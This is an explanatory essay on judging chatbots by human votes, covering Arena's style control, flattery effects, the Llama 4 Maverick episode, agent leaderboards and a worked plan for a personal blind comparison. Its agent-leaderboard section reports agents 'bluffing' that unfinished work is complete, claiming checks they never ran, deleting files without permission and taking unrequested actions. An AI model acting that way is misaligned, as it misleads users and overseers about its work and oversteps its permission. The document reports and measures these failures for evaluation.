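In 2024 many people wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Arena while Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* tested whether length and formatting were responsible by adding terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model, a method called style control. Arena later added terms for position and organization in the same way.

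Each vote gets four extra numbers, for the differences between the two replies in length, headers, bold text and lists. The length number is the difference divided by the total:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

For replies of 520 and 500 tokens (word fragments), this is about 0.02. For replies of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The software rescales the four numbers so that their effects are comparable, then finds the model strengths and style effects that together best fit the votes:

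log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length difference + 0.031 × list difference + 0.024 × header difference + 0.019 × bold difference

Assuming the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one unit multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28. Between two equally strong models, the longer reply then wins 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points. A one-unit advantage in all three kinds of formatting together adds only about 13 points.

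Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the model. The coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Longer replies tend to contain more lists and bold text, so these higher coefficients included some of the effect of length.

The same problem could arise with length and strength. If one model always wrote 400 words and another always wrote 200, the software could hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of content. It can do so because each model writes long replies to some prompts and short ones to others.

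Style control moved several models a long way in the 2024 ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Correcting for length can also remove too much. A chatbot that works through a math problem step by step will write a longer reply and is more likely to get the answer right. If judges vote for the right answer, the correction may attribute some of those votes to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials, in which judges might see the same content at different lengths.

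Arena has since made style control part of its normal practice. It found that style effects stayed fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. But that August it noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it switched the search leaderboard to a plain Bradley–Terry model while it investigated.

The announcement didn't explain the difference, but extra length may be useful more often in search, where replies contain nearly twice as many checkable claims as in text chat. Whatever the reason, a correction estimated from one kind of task may be wrong for another.

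### How much can style alone predict?

Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from the 2025 data using only 11 features of style and tone, such as word count, sentence length and bullet points. None of the features measured what the replies meant. Given one battle that a model won and one that a model lost, the program scored the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor by far.

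Liu also reports a McFadden R² of 0.044 and takes it to mean that style leaves about 96% of the variation in preferences unexplained. But this statistic measures how much a set of predictions improves on a constant guess, not the share of variation explained, and it is low whenever votes are hard to predict. If every vote had a 60–40 favorite, a forecaster who knew the favorite each time would score only 0.029. So the low figure doesn't mean that quality accounts for the rest.

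Liu then looked at pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Predictions based on style were still right 58.5% of the time, while those based on which models were competing were right only 53% of the time. Liu concluded that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

That conclusion is too strong. When pairs are chosen for similar win rates, the models' names are necessarily almost useless for predicting votes, so style needed little predictive power to do better. Style can also reflect quality on a particular prompt. A chatbot that misunderstands a question might write one short paragraph while the other chatbot writes four useful ones, and a judge who votes for the longer answer may be choosing it for its usefulness rather than its formatting.

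### Isn't style part of quality?

The boiler email to the tenant is better when the repair deadline has its own paragraph than when the whole email is one block of text. Arena accepts this, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." Its main concern is that a stylish reply may hide errors, and it now tries to find those errors directly instead of treating style as a sign of them.

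The ordinary ranking estimates which model's replies people prefer as written, while the style-controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if the replies had the same length and formatting. The voting website for GPT-5 and GPT-4o similarly imposed a uniform format on both models' replies.

The style-controlled ranking is more useful to people who regularly add instructions such as "under 100 words, no bullet points" to their prompts, because they set the style themselves. Most people presumably accept the default style, so the ordinary ranking suits them better. Neither ranking measures whether the repair deadline in the email is legally correct.

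### Do people vote for flattery?

If judges reward compliments, a chatbot could gain votes by praising users' weak ideas. Liu included an automatic flattery score among the 11 features and found no sign that it affected the result (p = 0.72). With 98,000 battles, the analysis would probably have detected a change of about half a percentage point in win rate for a one-standard-deviation difference in flattery. This is fairly good evidence that, on average, obvious flattery has little effect on votes in Arena.

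A score based on surface features is weaker evidence about subtle flattery than about open compliments. It could easily miss a chatbot that flatters someone by agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow is a sensible plan. The average score may also hide differences between prompts, because a request for feedback on a poem leaves much more room for flattery than a request for a Python function. Surge AI's evaluators, whose conversations were personal, noted sycophancy more often in GPT-4o than in GPT-5 but chose GPT-4o at least as often.

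Neither result isolates the effect of flattery, because the replies also differed in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would add praise or agreement to a random half of a set of replies and change nothing else. If some replies contained errors, the experiment could also measure whether praise makes people more willing to choose a wrong answer. The same design could test the effect of confidence by comparing "the deadline is 14 days" with "the deadline is probably 14 days".

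Votes on other websites suggest that people reward some qualities more than careful argument. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. It ranks each answer only against other answers to the same question, so that popular questions don't distort the results. Higher-ranked answers tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable wording, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes.

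Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were true, and an upvote doesn't necessarily mean the reader checked the argument. People who browse Reddit may want to be entertained, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form probably has other priorities.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but it had entered a different version on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental." Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, promised to add the downloadable version, and changed its policies.

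Even if every vote for the experimental version was sincere and properly blind, its score could mislead readers, who could reasonably assume it described the model they were able to download. Arena now requires companies to confirm that the two versions match, and it removes a model from the leaderboard if it doesn't stay publicly accessible for at least 30 days after launch.

Even if Meta had released the experimental version, readers would have needed to interpret its score carefully. When a company tunes a model to win votes, training directly rewards only what voters notice, such as a warm tone or a thorough-looking list. A tuned model can therefore gain many points without becoming more accurate, although it may also become more helpful in ways that users rightly value.

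Votes can be used as a training target. In October 2026 Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its own pairwise votes, which helped move one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live leaderboard. The training also rewarded the models for meeting explicit written criteria, so the improvement can't be attributed to votes alone. Adding such criteria is one way to keep a model from learning only what appeals to voters at first glance.

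### What can votes measure that an exam can't?

Most requests to chatbots, including the one for an email to the landlord, have no single correct answer. Arena's fact-checkers found nothing to check in either reply in 24% of the text battles they audited, so a factuality score can't help people choose a chatbot for those prompts.

Users are also the final authority on some kinds of quality. If Ana finds an email too aggressive to send, no expert can prove her wrong about her own reaction. She has less authority on usefulness. She knows whether the email is ready to send, but she votes before the landlord responds, so she can't yet know whether it will get the boiler repaired.

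Live prompts are also hard to memorize. If an exam always uses the same questions, a company can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without improving the model much elsewhere. This is harder on Arena, where users keep writing new prompts. A company with access to past prompts can still train for typical ones, but the model then has to learn to handle that kind of prompt rather than memorize specific answers.

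Replacing human judges with AI models would save money and time but introduce a different bias. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own replies 70% more often than people do. An AI judge might be better than a hurried visitor at spotting a false claim but worse at deciding which of two replies is more pleasant to read, especially if it wrote one of them.

### Ranking agents without pairwise votes

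People can compare two emails in a minute, but few would want to compare two programs that each took an hour to build and contain thousands of lines of code. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It assigns a model to each session at random, records how the session goes and compares the average results, so users don't have to compare two agents (Arena, 2026). Because assignment is random, no model systematically gets easier tasks or more patient users.

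The first version combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed mistakes when the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from its own command-line errors
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

The first three still depend on what users think, so the leaderboard has moved further from pairwise votes than from preference. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing." A bluff may count as a success if the user doesn't notice it.

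Scores based on behavior can also mislead. Arena originally scored how agents handled corrections using only what happened after a user had complained. An agent that needed correcting in 2 of 100 turns and fixed one of the mistakes would score 50%, while one that needed correcting in 30 turns and fixed 24 would score 80%, although most people would rather work with the first. In September 2026 Arena began counting every turn it could judge, so that agents also earned credit for getting things right the first time. Two weeks later it made a similar change to the score for command-line errors, which had left out sessions without any.

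By November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5.2, by 1,346 to 1,338. The index also lists cost, which a vote between two unnamed replies leaves out. A typical task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5, and for many buyers that difference would settle which model is better.

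The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on October 8, 2026, comes closest to measuring safety. It compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions by how often they failed in three ways. 杨's *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (2026) lists these as taking actions nobody requested, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Newer generations generally did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

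OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the highest-scoring models on the index, although no OpenAI model ranked above 23rd on the text leaderboard in mid-November. The rankings cover different work, so they don't contradict each other, but a buyer who relied only on chat votes would have had little reason to consider OpenAI's models for agent work.

It is hard to rank models by how often they make rare failures. With 90,000 sessions spread across 27 models, each model had about 3,300 sessions on average. If one model deleted files without permission once in every 1,000 sessions and another did so twice as often, the expected counts would be about three and seven. In roughly 18% of such comparisons, the worse model would by chance look at least as safe as the better one.

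## How can one person run a comparison worth reporting?

With 100 prompts and about four hours of judging, one person can get a fairly reliable answer about which of two chatbots suits their work. Suppose Nora manages rental flats and pays for chatbot A, which she uses for emails to tenants, contract summaries and spreadsheet formulas. A friend recommends chatbot B, which costs the same. Moving her saved chats and learning new habits would be a nuisance, so she would switch only if she preferred B's replies about 65% of the time or more.

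Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users, for *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of these, 82% said they had tested chatbots on their own work, most often by trying tasks from it or comparing two models' replies side by side.

Unless the tester plans when to stop, the result can depend on when they do. In *It's so easy to fool yourself*, a blogger asked four models for slogans promoting journaling and built a small app that showed random pairs of slogans. After more than 30 comparisons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first and Grok 3 last. After more than 50, the order of all four models had reversed. The blogger attributed the reversal to unstable preferences, but chance could explain it just as well, because each model had appeared in only about 25 comparisons by then.

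### Deciding what would justify a switch

Detecting a true win rate of 65% with 80% power takes about 87 decisive comparisons. Nora expects to call a tie about one time in eight, so 100 prompts should be enough. She writes down that she will judge all 100 before counting anything, leave ties out of the win rate, and switch if B wins at least 65% of the decisive comparisons.

If her true win rate for B is 65%, she will switch about half the time under this rule. That does no harm, because at 65% she doesn't mind which chatbot she uses. If the true rate is 75%, she will switch 98% of the time, and if it is 55%, about 3% of the time.

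Nora's plan resembles an n-of-1 trial, a medical trial with a single patient. In the design Gordon Guyatt and colleagues described in 1986, the patient takes a drug and a placebo in a series of pairs, in random order, and neither patient nor doctor knows which is which. Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians*, recommend such trials for decisions about one patient's care, especially when a treatment's effect varies widely between patients. They also advise deciding in advance how large an effect would matter, as Nora did with her 65%.

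Nora can make more comparisons than a patient in an n-of-1 trial. She can read two emails in a couple of minutes, while each treatment period can take weeks, and the median trial has only six periods.

### Drawing the prompts

Nora lists the prompts she sent to chatbot A over six months, excluding any that contain tenants' private details or depend on files she no longer has. That leaves 640. If one long dispute produced 30 similar prompts, she keeps one. Before generating any new replies, she draws 120 prompts at random, 100 for the comparison and 20 for a control described below. A random draw gives each kind of task roughly its usual share of the sample.

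The person running the comparison uses her prompts as she originally wrote them, because wording can change which model wins. Itzhak and colleagues had AI models rewrite coding problems to suit imaginary users and then judge the replies from those users' points of view. For an imaginary beginner, one model's win rate against another rose from 9% with the original prompts to 94% with the personalized ones. With prompts that were rewritten but not personalized, it was 8%. The judges were AI models, so the shift may be smaller with real beginners.

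Prompts from past use have two drawbacks. Nora has probably learned to phrase requests in a way that suits chatbot A and to avoid tasks it does badly, which gives A an advantage. She may also remember A's original replies, though she can reduce this risk by leaving out prompts from the most recent month. Chatters and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where patients filling in a questionnaire can recall their earlier answers.

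Nora also shouldn't pick the prompts that produce the most interesting differences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant supplied 100 recent prompts, and an AI model screened the replies for the 15 pairs in which stored personal facts had made the biggest difference. That is a sensible way to study memory, but Nora would learn only which chatbot she prefers when the two differ greatly, which may be rare in her work.

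### Generating and hiding the replies

Nora pays for one month of chatbot B, since its free version may use a weaker model. She generates all the replies within a day or two, in case either company updates its model, and starts a new chat for each prompt. She leaves both chatbots on their default settings, except that she turns memory off. She keeps the first reply to each prompt, even if it is a refusal.

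Switching memory off makes the test fairer but less like daily use. Under ordinary instructions, people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the reply written with memory 39% of the time and the one written without it 42%. The effect seemed to depend on the model. People preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory by 48% to 37%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without it by 60% to 31%. If Nora relies on memory every day, she could give both chatbots the same short note about her job.

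Next, a friend or a short script puts each pair of replies into a document as "left" and "right" and saves the key in a separate file. Liip, a company that builds chatbots for organizations, does this with its own software. The software generates all the answers beforehand and shuffles them using a seed, a starting number that can reproduce the same order later. Nora can use a seed to check afterward that nobody altered the key.

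She should also test the script on a few pairs where it's obvious which chatbot wrote which reply, because she probably wouldn't notice if it mixed up her votes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people chose between AI replies and the researchers secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine people didn't notice any of the swaps, and the reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as long as those they gave for their real choices.

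Open WebUI's *Evaluation* describes a ready-made alternative, a chat program that can pick models at random and rank them from a user's ratings. But Nora would do better to keep her own tally for this test, because if she regenerates a reply with the same model and rates one version, the program adds both a win and a loss to that model's totals.

### Judging in short sessions

At two minutes a pair, 120 pairs take four hours, which Nora splits into five sessions. Each session has 20 real comparisons and four controls in random order, with chatbot A on the left in ten of the 20. In the aiblewmymind test, every reader saw the rounds in the same order because the newsletter platform couldn't shuffle them. Its organizers also admit they shuffled the letters poorly, and many readers assumed each letter always meant the same chatbot.

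Doctors balance the order of treatments in a similar way. A purely random order might be AAAABBBB, so a patient who dropped out halfway would never try treatment B. Blocks of two guarantee one A and one B in every pair of periods, but they make the next treatment easier to guess. The order within Nora's blocks of 20 is harder to guess.

For each pair, Nora chooses left, right or tie, and she can also record whether the winner was slightly or much better. According to *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the AI company Cohere, counting the strength of preferences didn't change the ranking of models, but the extra options made judges more confident in their ratings. If a reply contains a fact that matters, such as a notice period, she looks it up before voting. After voting, she guesses which reply came from chatbot A, because she has used A for so long that she may recognize its replies.

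A short comment on each pair, such as "B invented a clause", is also useful because it is more informative than a vote. Liip found that comments often revealed problems that automatic scoring missed. But *Aligning to Illusions* shows that people can easily explain a choice they never made, so the recorded vote should decide the result, even if a comment seems to contradict it.

### What happens when one model writes both replies?

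In the 20 control pairs, the same chatbot wrote both replies. Chatbot A wrote ten of the pairs and chatbot B wrote the other ten. Nora doesn't know which pairs are controls.

Placebo pairs come from food testing, where researchers serve people two identical samples and ask which they prefer. Kim, Lee and colleagues did this with potato chips, orange juice and cookies in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008). Most people stated a preference between the identical samples, even though they could have answered "no preference."

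Nora's controls are slightly different because a chatbot rarely writes the same reply twice, so she may have a good reason to prefer one of the two. She can't use exact copies because identical text is much easier to spot than identical orange juice. Her controls therefore measure how often she picks a reply when both come from the same chatbot, whether she is guessing or has noticed a real difference.

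Suppose she calls 3 of the 20 controls a tie (15%) and 12 of the 100 real comparisons (12%). She then states a preference almost as often when one chatbot wrote both replies as when each reply came from a different chatbot. Stating a preference in 88 real comparisons is therefore no evidence that the chatbots differ, and only the split of those 88 votes between A and B can show a difference.

Food researchers also use placebo pairs in two more formal ways. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using them as a baseline for a significance test and to identify and remove judges who avoid saying "no preference." Nora is the only judge, so she can't remove anyone. The baseline isn't practical for her either, because Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) found in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that one such test produces too many false positives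 unless the baseline comes from a very large sample. Nora doesn't need it, because with sides shuffled, two equally good chatbots should split her decisive votes evenly.

The controls also help measure position bias. Suppose Nora chose the left-hand reply in 9 of the 17 decisive controls and 47 of the 88 decisive real comparisons, or 56 of 105 altogether (53%). A split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than half the time, so it is no sign of a bias, though a small one could still exist. In the data for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), people favored the second reply by 5.1%, but stronger models may have written more of the second replies.

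Finally, Nora could judge ten of the real pairs again a week later with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons this way, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* the figure was 68%. Ten repeats are too few to show which figure is closer to Nora's own, but if she changes six of the ten verdicts, she has reason to doubt the rest.

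### What does a score of 54 to 34 show?

After the last session, Nora opens the key. She preferred chatbot B 54 times and chatbot A 34 times, with 12 ties. Excluding ties, B's win rate is 54 / 88, or 61%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 71% and a p-value of about 0.04. Counting each tie as half a win, as Cohere does, would give B 60%.

The result is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that Nora prefers B's replies for the kind of work she did in those months. If one vote had gone to A instead of B, the score would have been 53 to 35 and the p-value 0.07.

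By her own rule, Nora should stay with chatbot A, because 61% is below 65%. She can't be certain, since the interval includes 65%, and a true rate of exactly 65% would produce 54 or fewer wins about 27% of the time. If she had started by treating every win rate as equally likely, there would be about a 23% chance that her true rate is above 65%. With the skeptical prior used earlier for small trials, the chance would be under 1%. Nora probably prefers B, but probably not by enough to justify switching.

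Someone who was choosing a first chatbot and had nothing to move could reasonably pick B on the same votes.

The result is very weak evidence of what other people prefer. Nora cast all 88 decisive votes, so they may be only as informative about people in general as roughly nine independent votes. Her prompts are also unusual because so many involve emails about boilers.

Medical researchers accept the same limit. *Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials* states that a trial on one patient can't be generalized unless researchers combine the results of several such trials. To learn something about property managers like themselves, ten of Nora's colleagues could each run the test on their own prompts, then average the ten win rates and see how much they vary.

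### Reporting the result

Nora could report her test in two sentences:

> In a blind test on 100 prompts from my own property-management work, I preferred chatbot B's reply 54 times and chatbot A's 34 times, with 12 ties. Excluding ties, B won 61% of comparisons (95% interval 51% to 71%). I had decided beforehand to switch only if B won at least 65%, so I'm staying with A.

A typical headline for the same result would be "I ran 100 blind tests, and there's a new king of chatbots." It leaves out that one person judged every reply, that the prompts came from one job, and that the winner didn't do well enough for the tester to switch. "B wins by 20 points" would be arithmetically correct but would make a lead with a wide error range look precise.

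The rest of the report can fit in a short table. The reporting guideline for n-of-1 trials, as *N-of-1 trials* describes it, calls for the planned design, the method of randomizing the order, and an explanation of any change from the plan. Nora's version might look like this:

| What to report | Nora's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Switch from A to B if B wins at least 65% of decisive comparisons |
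| Chatbots | Full model names, paid versions, default settings, memory off, dates of the replies |
| Prompts | Random draw of 100 from 640 of her own, before generating any replies |
| Judge | Nora alone, in five sessions |
| Blinding | Names hidden, sides shuffled by a script; Nora identified chatbot A in 57 of 100 pairs |
| Result | 54–34 for B, 12 ties, 95% interval 51% to 71%, p = 0.04 |
| Controls | 20 same-model pairs: 3 ties, 9 votes for the left, 8 for the right |
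| Changes from the plan | Fourth session two days late |

She should also publish the prompts and replies if they contain nothing private, so that readers can judge a few pairs for themselves.

Some people already state the limits of their personal tests clearly. The show How I AI tested Claude Sonnet 5 on a fixed set of prompts, with model names removed from the replies. AI judges assessed the results, and the host decided whether each was good enough to use. The host wrote that the benchmark reflects "these workflows, these constraints, and my own product taste" and didn't present it as a universal ranking.

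### With time for only 20 comparisons

A smaller version takes under an hour of judging. Nora draws 20 prompts at random from her history, generates one reply from each chatbot, and asks a friend to randomize which side each reply appears on and keep the record of which chatbot wrote it. She skips the controls, because a handful would reveal almost nothing. She keeps the random draw and the hidden names, because they take little effort and matter as much in a small test as in a large one.

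Suppose she prefers B 12 times and A 6 times, with 2 ties. B's win rate is 67%, higher than in the large test, but the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 84% and the p-value is 0.24. An honest report would be:

> In a quick blind test on 20 of my own prompts, I preferred chatbot B 12 times and chatbot A 6 times, with 2 ties. That's too few prompts to tell which one I really prefer.

A two-to-one split for B in 18 votes is also consistent with a small preference for A, so the headline "B beats A two to one" would overstate the result.

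The small test can still help with a decision that is easy to reverse. If B's true win rate with Nora is 65% and she calls no ties, B will win a test of 20 comparisons about 91% of the time, with a coin toss settling any 10–10 score. The score will reach statistical significance in only about a quarter of such tests. She could therefore use B for a month based on a 12–6 score, without claiming to have shown that it is better.

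A person can choose one option most often by chance, without preferring it. In *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?*, 15 young people repeatedly chose between noise-reduction settings without knowing which was which. The researchers counted the setting each person chose most often as that person's preference. By this rule, 12 preferred noise reduction on, two preferred it off, and one had no preference. But a person with no preference will seldom split their choices exactly evenly, so some of those 14 preferences may have been due to chance.

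Group results can be steadier than individual ones. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2018) had 90 people compare two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks under three test designs. The group preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time, but many individuals changed their answers between designs. Nora can't add more people to a test of her own taste, so she can get a steadier answer only by adding prompts.

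### A checklist for other people's comparisons

- **How many decisive comparisons were there?** With 100, the error range is about 10 points either way. With 10, it is about 30.
- **Who judged?** Many votes from one person mostly show that person's taste.
- **Did the judges know the names?** If so, the result may partly reflect their opinion of the companies.
- **Who chose the prompts, and when?** The tester should have chosen them before seeing any replies.
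- **Are the prompts like yours?** A test on coding puzzles is little help to someone who writes emails.
- **Did the tester fix the number of comparisons in advance and report all of them?** If not, the winner may come from when the tester stopped or what the tester left out.
- **Would changing one or two verdicts change the winner?** If so, treat the result as a tie that needs more votes.
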